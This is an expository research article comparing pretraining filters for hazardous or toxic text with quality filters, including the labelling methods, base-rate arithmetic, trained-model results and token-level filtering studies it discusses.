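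For ordinary prose and code the team used perplexity, which falls as a model improves, so they turned it round:

$$\text{score}=2-\frac{\text{perplexity with filtering}}{\text{perplexity without filtering}}$$

A 3% rise in perplexity gives a value of 0.97, and no change gives 1. At the chosen threshold, none of the harmless measures dropped significantly. The mathematics results were noisy, with some thresholds appearing to help and others to hurt. When the team filtered too aggressively, results on ordinary chemistry and biology dropped first.

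Anthropic has since tried an alternative that keeps the hazardous text in the training data. Training routes what the model learns about each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity, into its own module, which the developer can delete afterwards. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that text, and developers can produce several versions of a model from one training run by deleting different modules. Developers presumably still have to sort the text by field, so the method may still need classifiers.

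### Talking about harm and promoting it

A page can discuss a danger without adding to it, which is one reason harm is hard to define in a prompt. HarmFormer, the classifier introduced in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), is designed to make this distinction. It sorts web pages into three classes for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses it neutrally, as a news report or a clinical guideline would. A toxic page promotes it or helps someone do it.

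Researchers at Microsoft wrote a prompt for labelling pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked it against 491 pages that two experts had labelled. The experts' agreement with each other scored 0.77, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. On toxic pages the prompt had an F1 score of 0.83. The researchers then had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, and used roughly 250,000 of the results to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer scored 0.85, though only against GPT-4o's labels. It did worst on hate and violence, at 0.51. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported something hateful without endorsing it.

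The prompt also gave an estimate of how much of each class three public corpora contain:

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Topical pages, which discuss harmful subjects without harmful intent, are three times as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of news, health and law pages in cleaned corpora. A filter that flags pages by subject rather than intent would wrongly remove many of these pages from FineWeb.

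For weapons knowledge, though, intent is a poor guide. The scheme lists tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, and so worth keeping, yet an attacker could learn from one as easily as a defender. The influenza lecture from the first section shows no bad intent. The three classes work for text whose attitude makes it harmful, but a filter for dangerous knowledge has to measure what a reader could do with a page, which is much closer to measuring how educational the page is.

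### When the target is rare

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Pretraining* that a harm filter can be built in much the same way as a filter for educational value. They took the FineWeb sample used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores educational value, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade the pages for harm on the same 0-to-5 scale. They then trained classifiers on embeddings to predict those grades.

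Most of the differences came from the rarity of harmful pages. Nearly all the pages scored 0, so a classifier could do well by labelling everything safe. Maini and colleagues added thousands of toxic posts and comments from elsewhere, and when training their larger embedding models they gave harmful pages 100 times the weight. To catch as many harmful pages as possible, they also scored each page with both an embedding classifier and a language model and took the higher score. This led to false alarms. One of the language models they tried gave a student's account of building motorised sunglasses a 4 out of 5, with self-harm and possible exposure to radiation listed as the reasons.

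Rarity also distorts the reported scores. If a share $\pi$ of documents is hazardous, and a filter flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 0.5% of a million documents are hazardous, a filter with 94% recall flags 4,700 of the 5,000 hazardous ones. If it also flags 5% of the 995,000 harmless documents, that adds 49,750 false alarms, so only about 9% of the 54,450 flagged documents are hazardous. The filter's F1 score on the million documents is 0.16. On a test set split evenly between the two classes, the same filter would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.94. For even half the flags on the million documents to be correct, the filter would have to flag only about 0.5% of the harmless ones.

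Published scores need the same correction. On a public set of 1,680 short texts, 522 of them toxic, HarmFormer had a precision of 64% and a recall of 84%, so it flagged about 21% of the harmless texts. If it had the same recall and false positive rate on Common Crawl, where 4.1% of pages are toxic, about 14% of the pages it flagged would be toxic. The real figure is probably higher, since texts collected for testing moderation tools are likely to be harder to classify than a typical web page.

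Chen and colleagues read samples of the text their filter flagged and found that they matched the target, so its precision on real text was presumably well above 9%. But reading flagged documents cannot show how many the filter missed, so much of the recall lost to a high threshold like 0.939 would go unnoticed.

A first stage that takes little compute reduces false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues send a document to their classifier only if it contains at least two words from a list, so 91.58% of documents skip the classifier. If all the hazardous documents in the example were among the remaining 8.42%, they would make up 5.9% of what the classifier receives, and its precision would rise from 9% to 54%. In practice it would rise less, because the harmless documents that remain are full of words like "pathogen" and are the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Rathi and Radford instead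 classify single tokens, so a false alarm need not delete the whole document.

Quality filters mostly avoid this arithmetic, because a developer who keeps the top 10% of pages has decided in advance how common the target will be. But a developer searching for rare, valuable text, such as the one page in 200 that contains a worked proof, faces the same arithmetic as one searching for weapons text and could use the same remedies.

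### The two filters part by part

So far, safety work has borrowed more from capability work than the reverse. Hazard filters adopted the methods of grading a sample of documents, training a smaller model to reproduce the grades, and scoring text by the difference in loss between two models, all of which were developed to train better models. Safety work has contributed less to capability work: word lists, a practised way of turning written rules into a classifier, and experience in finding rare kinds of text. The definition of the hazard and the expertise behind it remain specific to safety work.

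| Part | Hazard filter | Quality filter | Shared or specific | Which use had it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Grades for harm from GPT-4o-mini (Maini and colleagues); 198,184 documents labelled partly by experts (O'Brien and colleagues) | Grades for educational value from Llama; text from sources presumed good | Grading by a large model is shared; the definition of harm is specific | Quality, 2024 |
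| Scorer | Small fine-tuned model, fastText, difference in loss, list of names | fastText, regression on embeddings, difference in loss | Nearly all shared; the list of dangerous names is specific | Quality for the difference in loss, 2010; obscenity filters for word lists |
| Test set | Model-written answers to WMDP and MMLU questions (Chen and colleagues); 491 pages judged by experts (Mendu and colleagues) | Held-back pages with grades from the same large model | Held-back labels followed by training runs are shared; WMDP is specific | Quality |
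| Cut | Remove documents above a score, with missed hazards usually the worse error | Keep the top 10%, or grades of 3 and above | Comparing models at several cutoffs is shared; the direction and the preference for recall are specific | Quality: Moore and Lewis compared eight cutoffs in 2010 |
| Cost | 0.83% of training compute for the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues | 6,000 H100 hours for FineWeb-Edu | A small model reading the corpus is shared; clearing most documents by keyword works because hazards are rare | Quality for the small copy; toxicity filters for the keyword stage |

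## Whether quality filters and hazard filters remove the same text

A quality filter and a hazard filter can share nearly all their components and still delete different pages. How much a developer loses by using both depends on whether the quality filter already deletes most hazardous text or is more likely to keep it than other text.

Counting how much hazardous text a quality filter deletes doesn't settle the matter, because some quality filters delete nearly everything. Suppose a filter removes a share $q$ of all text and a share $q_h$ of the hazardous text. The hazardous share of what remains then changes by a factor of

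$$\frac{1-q_h}{1-q}$$

A quality filter makes hazardous text rarer in the training data if it keeps a smaller share of hazardous pages than of pages overall, and more common if it keeps a larger share. DCLM's filter keeps 10% of pages. If it kept 40% of the pages on virology methods, it would remove most of them, but they would be four times as common in the training text as they were before filtering.

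### Most toxic sentences survive quality filtering

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) mainly studied which people filters erase from training data, but they also collected the numbers needed for this calculation. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and searched them for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, finding about 128,000 in each sample. They then ran seven filters on the text around those mentions: two lists of offensive words, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers.

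The quality classifiers followed the GPT-3 design. Each learned to tell 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web pages. One used Wikipedia articles as its good documents, and the other used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A sentence counted as toxic if the word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it.

| Good documents | All sentences kept | Toxic sentences kept | Change in toxic share |
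|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | × 1.06 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 55% | 69.3% | × 1.26 |

(The paper's running text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5%, which would make the first factor 1.10.) Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety. Their figures support a slightly stronger conclusion, since toxic sentences survived both quality filters more often than sentences in general.

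Some of this may come from how toxicity was defined. One word list removed far more than the other list or any toxicity classifier, so it probably supplied most of the sentences counted as toxic. Its most common matches included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the other list's included "married to". Some flagged sentences were presumably ordinary biography, which a filter trained on Wikipedia would probably keep. The factors could be lower for truly abusive sentences, perhaps below 1.

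The toxicity classifiers also differed from each other. Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring online comments, flagged 459 sentences, while a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. A third tool, profanity-check, flagged 2,155 but matched only 35.8% of fastText's choices. Since filters with the same purpose differ this much, a quality filter is unlikely to match any of them closely.

The filters also differed in whose mentions they removed. The stricter word list cut 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among the women whose mentions were removed by this list and the other harm filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The quality filter based on Reddit links cut a larger share of mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

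### Opposite effects on trained models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested the same question in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They filtered for quality with the classifier used to select training data for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. They used Perspective API to filter for toxicity. They tried each filter at several thresholds, and also in reverse, removing the text rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity.

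After further training on question answering, the models trained on C4 compared with one trained on the unfiltered corpus as follows:

| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
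| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

The rows that keep about three quarters of the corpus are the most useful to compare, because their filters removed similar amounts of text. Removing the lowest-quality quarter raised the score, while removing the most toxic quarter lowered it. With such different effects, the two filters cannot have removed mostly the same pages.

Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text and recognise it better, while toxicity filtering made them produce less of it and recognise it less well. The models recognised toxic text best when Longpre and colleagues removed from the training data the pages that were least toxic.

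Books explain part of the pattern. Of the 22 sources in the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high for quality, since a novel can be both well edited and obscene. Toxic documents as a group scored higher for quality than non-toxic ones. Training without the books, about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output but also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. Books can't explain all of it, though, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also made models more toxic. If text simply ranged from bad to good, there would be no obvious reason for removing either end to increase toxicity.

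These models were small, and their quality filter predates the educational classifiers that many developers now use. Some newer evidence covers corpora, though not trained models. Mendu and colleagues found nearly the same share of toxic pages in FineWeb as in the raw crawl, but a different mix. Toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, while pages promoting self-harm, mostly through extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, rose from 0.9% to 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the samples from before and after cleaning did not contain the same pages, but it suggests that ordinary cleaning works well on pornography and poorly on harmful advice written in normal prose.

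### Toxic text that made correction easier

Toxic text can be useful in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 fixed and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the mix. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each mix, then tried to make the models less toxic.

They expected the added posts to help because of how models represent concepts. A model appears to represent many concepts as directions in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured the entanglement of concept $i$ as

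$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of the concept, as a vector of length one. At 0 the concept has a direction to itself, and at 1 it shares a line with another concept. In a toy model with 12 patterns squeezed into four dimensions, entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the pattern became more common in training. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen more of it should represent it more separately, and developers should be able to suppress it with less damage to everything else.

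The results mostly fit. The scores below measure toxicity out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Fine-tuning on examples and fine-tuning on preferences are two common forms of further training.

| Correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
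| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The strong-steering row overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged that model's ordinary writing more, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had a lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The best share could be quite different for a larger model.

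This does not apply to weapons knowledge. A developer wants a model to recognise abuse without producing it, so knowing about abuse is harmless or even helpful, whereas knowledge of nerve agents is itself the hazard. Someone with a copy of the model can also remove the correction. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps of further training.

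### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* describes a compromise between deleting harmful pages and leaving them unchanged. Maini and colleagues scored pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scored 1 to 3 so that the facts came with context and warnings. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into short moral lessons.

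They tested the steps on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model went through safety training and then ordinary training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
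| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deleting every page with any sign of harm made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues think this happened because it had never learnt what harmful material looks like. That would agree with the 4chan experiment, though a five-point gap between single models is not strong evidence. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 42.8% with all pages and 42.7% with only those scored 0, so at this scale the harmful pages seem to have contributed very little to general ability.

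A further step brought the success rate down to about 8%. The team inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of their length, so that the trained model could estimate at each step of generation how likely the marker was to come next. A search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations for which the marker was most likely and chose among the rest. Timing also seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting the measures midway through pretraining gave the safest models under normal generation, while starting them at the beginning was best with the search procedure.

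The pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote came from FineWeb-Edu, so they had already passed a filter for educational value. The rewritten corpus has more than 100 billion tokens, but its size is weak evidence of how much harmful text the team started with, because they used 12 different prompts.

### Abusive text and technical hazards

Nearly all of this evidence concerns abusive text. Technical hazards are different because accuracy and detail make a page on culturing viruses both more dangerous and more educational.

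| | A quality filter would probably keep it | A quality filter would probably delete it |
|---|---|---|
| **Abusive text** | A well-edited novel full of slurs. *Measured:* 69–91% of toxic sentences survived (Stranisci and Hardmeier) | A spam page full of slurs. *Measured:* the other 9–31% |
| **Technical hazard** | A virology methods paper. *Partly measured:* word-list matches in a corpus already selected for quality (O'Brien and colleagues) | A spam page repeating a rumour about a weapon. *Not measured* |

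For technical hazards, the best available count comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who started from a version of DCLM, a corpus that had already passed a quality filter. Their list of biology terms matched 8.42% of its documents and 9.36% of the documents in the mix for the last stage of training, which had more instructional and specialised text. A classifier then checked the matches in that mix and flagged 4.96% of all its documents. So a good deal of the text that a hazard filter targets survives quality filtering. These percentages include harmless biology, because the team preferred deleting too much to missing something. There is no matching count for the raw web, so the factor at the start of this section remains unknown for weapons-relevant biology.

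Mendu and colleagues estimate that neutral discussion of illegal activity, a category that includes tutorials on ethical hacking, makes up 0.6% of pages in the raw crawl and 2.4% in FineWeb. This fourfold difference is only a rough hint about hacking text, because the category also covers debates about drug policy and advice on avoiding fraud, and tutorials may be a small part of it.

Whether a virology paper scores as high quality depends on the filter. The classifier that Longpre and colleagues used gave low scores to code and academic text, including the biomedical papers in PubMed. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that science was among the highest-scoring of 26 subject areas. But that classifier favours school-level writing, so a clear lecture on how influenza spreads between mammals might score better than the paper it draws on. If the concern is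 novices, the lecture may be the greater worry because they could follow it more easily.

The cell with the spam page and its rumour matters least, even though it is the one without data. Deleting that page doesn't reduce capability, but it also removes little danger if the rumour is false or vague. The conflict is in the lower left cell, where the quality filter had kept every page that is deleted for safety. A team could measure that cell properly with existing methods by running a quality classifier and a hazard classifier over the same sample of raw web pages, counting the four combinations, and having experts read some pages from each.

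### What a hazard score could tell someone selecting for capability

An abusiveness score would help little because it neither finds good text nor reliably identifies bad text, and the C4 results suggest that deleting pages based on it can lower a model's ability. Some dataset builders already treat quality and abusiveness as separate traits. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), for example, describes separate grading prompts for educational value, science and technology content, and toxicity.

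A score for weapons-relevant biology is more useful to a developer, because the highest-scoring pages are likely to be dense, specialised and drawn from a few branches of virology and microbiology. Someone building a model for virologists could keep those pages instead of deleting them and have a reasonable first selection of training data.

Outside those subjects the hazard score would be nearly useless, because a good hazard classifier scores almost everything else close to zero and so cannot rank a geometry proof above a shopping page. Even within biology, the score doesn't measure whether a page is correct or well explained. The methods paper and the spam rumour could both score high, and we would also need a quality score to tell them apart. The hazard score also cannot predict how much a page would improve a model.

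The labelled examples used to train a hazard classifier may be more useful than the scores it produces. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish hazardous material from ordinary biology documents and general text. A developer could leave out the hazardous documents and train the same small model to separate ordinary biology from everything else, producing a selector for biology text that has nothing to do with weapons.

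## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

Filtering hazardous text by whole documents is imprecise. An article about indoor farming may contain one sentence on foodborne bacteria, and a medical paper contains plenty of ordinary prose. When Rathi and Radford sorted educational web pages by subject, their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Deleting those pages would also remove the non-medical half, and it would still miss many medical tokens on other pages, because about 77% of all pages contained at least one.

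Stray sentences can affect what a model learns. Radford and others found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had picked up some basic French from English pages that happened to quote a little. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents to filter out weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested whether deleting only the unwanted tokens would work better.

### Masking a token and removing it

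Ordinary pretraining adds up the loss on every token. A token filter puts a switch $k_t$ in front of each term:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}k_t\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In loss masking, the switch is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged token when predicting later ones, but it isn't trained to predict the flagged token itself. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces the flagged token with a hidden marker so the model doesn't see it.

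Suppose the sentence is "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch" and the filter flags "insert the catheter". Under masking, the model reads all eight words but is not trained to predict those three. Under removal, it reads "The nurse will", then a run of markers, then "before lunch". Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from the phrase as context.

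### What happened to medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. They defined the forget set mostly by what medical exams cover. It included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. They wanted to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field, and measured it by the loss on biology papers and performance on MMLU's biology questions.

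To put the damage on one scale, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here the two $C$ terms are the training compute of a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same medical loss. For the largest model, the slowdown was around 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

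Each model's amount of training text was proportional to its size, so compute rises roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters after document filtering, and one of 22 million after token removal. The 22 million figure is well below the smallest model in the main series, so the 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line past its last point and is probably best read as "thousands". The gap between the two methods is far too wide for this uncertainty to change which one weakened the model more.

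Rathi and Radford varied the cut-offs on models with 521 million parameters so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any level of medical loss, token filtering also gave a lower biology loss than document filtering. On multiple-choice questions, the largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They scored slightly below the unfiltered model in biology and no worse than it in other subjects.

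The damage is clearest in free-response answers to health questions. The token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or a twentieth as often according to another figure in the same paper. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, another discussed temperatures below 10°C.

Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start.

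Token filtering was also harder to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their largest filtered models further on medical papers until they returned to the normal medical loss. This took about twice as much text after masking as after document filtering, and almost nine times as much after removal. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with models of up to a billion parameters and found a smaller advantage. Removal required 1.3 to 2.2 times as much text as document filtering. At a billion parameters, it required 230,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

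They also found that token filtering did more damage to biology. On exam questions at that size, it raised the loss on biology answers by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. But it also raised the loss on medical answers by 3.04, compared with 1.27, which is nearly the same ratio. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal medical loss, as Rathi and Radford did, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts theirs on biology.

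A study of ordinary data quality helps explain why removal beats masking by so much. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training corpus with plausible wrong words, then tried to repair the damage using a perfect list of where those words were. Masking the loss on the wrong words recovered none of the damage. Keeping the loss but marking the words as unreliable in the model's input recovered about 40%, because plausible wrong words do more harm as context for later predictions than as prediction targets. Medical text isn't wrong, so a model would gain knowledge from it as context even with its loss masked. Removal prevents this by taking the text out of the context as well.

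### Refusing questions about the missing subject

A model trained with token removal can still learn to refuse questions about the removed subject, even though Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text are better at recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

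Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because toxic sentences consist mostly of common words. This control is coarse, however. Token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

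### Building a classifier for tokens

Researchers can ask a large model whether a page is medical, but how to label every word is less obvious. Rathi and Radford got their labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to concepts a person can name.

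They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, which other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The labelling went like this:

1. One Claude model wrote a short description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of those features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
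3. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. That is how "insert the" gets the same label as "catheter".

As in the FineWeb-Edu recipe, the researchers labelled only a sample this way, then trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The training data contained 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

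The copy has to read in both directions, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may only become clear later in the sentence. Rathi and Radford trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and joined their internal representations of each token. On top they fitted a linear probe, a simple weighted sum:

$$q_t=\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}[\overrightarrow{h}_t;\overleftarrow{h}_t]+b\right)$$

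The two $h$ terms are the representations from the two models, $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and $q_t$ is the estimated probability that token $t$ is medical. Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$.

They arrived at this design step by step, scoring each version on educational web pages held back from training.

| Model under the probe | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
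| A 65-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu to fill in blanks | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models reading in opposite directions | 0.880 |
| The same, with half their training text from medical papers | 0.877 |
| The same, at 113 million parameters | 0.885 |
| The same, at 224 million parameters | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models built for the task beat large general ones, but the table only partly supports this. The largest gain came from replacing the fill-in-the-blanks model with a pair of models that predict one token at a time, one forwards and one backwards. Adding medical papers was the only step that directly tested specialised training text. It slightly lowered the test score, but slightly raised the score on a validation set made up mostly of academic papers. If the sizes in the last rows count each direction separately, as they do for the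 61-million-parameter pair, the final classifier is a bit larger than the general model it replaced. The 61-million-parameter pair is better evidence that a scorer that needs little compute is enough.

The document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.941, but made a worse filter. F1 scores for documents and tokens aren't comparable, because removing a correctly flagged page also removes any harmless text on it. But when Rathi and Radford set each token classifier to flag 20% of tokens and trained models on the filtered data, the classifiers with higher F1 scores generally suppressed medical knowledge with less damage to other knowledge. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because they tested their classifiers on exam answers written by a model, while Rathi and Radford used pages from the corpus they were going to filter.

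### Wrong labels and looser cut-offs

Labels for real hazards will be worse than these, so Rathi and Radford spoiled their own on purpose. They flipped each of the classifier's decisions with probability $r$. If the classifier was right a share $a$ of the time beforehand, its new error rate is

$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

With $a=0.89$, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. When the error rate was low, even small increases made the filter much less effective. The effect of further errors levelled off only once the labels were already bad.

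A looser cut-off can partly compensate for poor labels. If the filter flags anything remotely medical, it catches nearly all the medical text but also deletes a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but little medical text is left to learn from. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive masking gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as size increased. It also made every model somewhat worse at everything, so a developer with poor labels needs extra compute to make up for them.

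Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. In another test, Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token inherited that label. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels, although the gap in filtering grew with model size. A likely reason is that the mistakes cancel out. The word "because" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the probe learns that it doesn't indicate the subject, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones.

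Token classifiers could also outperform the weaker model that labeled their training data. When the researchers trained the larger classifier on labels from a 13-million-parameter model, it outperformed that model at the token level but was consistently worse at the document level.

### Rho-1 selects tokens to raise ability

Almost two years earlier, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had used the same masked loss in *Rho-1* to make models better at mathematics. They had noticed that most tokens contribute little to training. When they trained a small model on mathematical web pages, its loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. The loss stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

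They first trained a reference model on text of the kind they wanted, 500 million tokens of mathematics that people had selected or other models had written. They then scored each token by its excess loss, which they note is the holdout-loss formula of Mindermann and colleagues, here applied to single tokens:

$$L_\Delta(x_t)=L_\theta(x_t)-L_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model in training and "ref" is the reference model. The indicator $k_t$ is 1 for the 60–70% of tokens in each batch with the highest excess loss, and 0 for the rest.

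The two methods differ only in how they decide whether to keep each token. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 5.0 on the word "catheter". A reference model trained on medicine might have a loss of 2.0, so the excess is 3.0 and Rho-1 keeps the word. A reference model trained on mathematics might have a loss of 5.2, so the excess is −0.2 and Rho-1 drops it. If "the" in "insert the catheter" has a loss of 0.3 under every model, its excess is zero, so Rho-1 would probably skip it with either reference model. The hazard probe flags it because it belongs to a medical phrase.

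| | Rathi and Radford | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model trains on a token if | the probe gives it a low probability of being medical | its excess loss is among the top 60–70% in the batch |
| What the score measures | The subject of the token in its context | How much the model has left to learn from it, judged by a model of the desired text |
| Does the score change during training? | No | Yes |
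| Kind of training | From scratch, up to 1.8 billion parameters | Further training of finished models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters |
| Main result | Medical ability falls as if compute had been cut thousands of times | Average mathematics score rises from 21.6% to 38.1% (1.1 billion) and from 55.8% to 66.2% (7 billion) |

Both mathematics results come from training on 15 billion tokens, and the comparison models trained on the same text without masking. In a more general test with 80 billion tokens, token selection raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

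A good part of the gain in mathematics probably came from the reference text rather than from masking itself, since the comparison models made no use of those 500 million high-quality tokens. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, and scored tokens slightly differently, the average gain over six tests was only 3.3 points. A 1.1-billion-parameter reference model improved a 7-billion-parameter model by less than a point, so a small reference model wasn't much help to a larger model either. *ssToken* (2025), which extends the approach to fine-tuning, also treats the separate reference model as a limitation to work around.

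Masking also saves little computing. Lin and colleagues count 9 billion training tokens for their smaller model, but the model still had to process all 15 billion. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports the same problem in training speculative draft models. Masking tokens did not speed up training meaningfully because the hardware still processed the full sequence, so the researchers dropped whole examples instead.

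As a side effect of Rho-1's mathematics training, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly. A hazard filter is meant to have this effect, but Lin and colleagues list it as a limitation and suggest mixing in ordinary training to prevent overfitting. They also suggest that a reference model trained for harmlessness could make a model safer from the start of pretraining. The link between selecting tokens for capability and filtering them for safety was therefore in print by 2024, although Rathi and Radford credit a different line of work, on how much each piece of training text influences a model.

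### What a team selecting for capability could reuse

Token-level scoring was already public, so the hazard study revealed little new about it, but its results on removing tokens are more interesting. Lin and colleagues had avoided removing noisy tokens because that might change the text's meaning. Rathi and Radford removed a large share of the medical tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and saw only very slight harm to the models' answers on other subjects. That finding would be useful to a team that wanted to strip advertisements or garbled tables from good pages, and the result of Yuan and colleagues suggests that masking alone would not be enough.

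The low-compute scorer can be reused almost unchanged to select data for capability. Someone who wanted more mathematics could pick out the mathematical features of the same autoencoder, train the same pair of small models, and select the flagged tokens instead of filtering them out. They might not even need the autoencoder, since labels for whole documents worked nearly as well. The resulting scorer would detect mathematical text, but it wouldn't measure how useful a given token is to a given model. A small model can judge a token's subject for a large one, but usefulness seems harder to judge, given the weak result with the small reference model.

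The findings on label noise apply in part to selecting data for capability. Training on coarse labels should work for any subject with a distinctive vocabulary, but it may fail for quality, because good and poor explanations often differ in how they combine ordinary words. Capability teams already use a counterpart to the looser cut-off when they keep only the top 10% of pages, which also discards good text to remove bad text.

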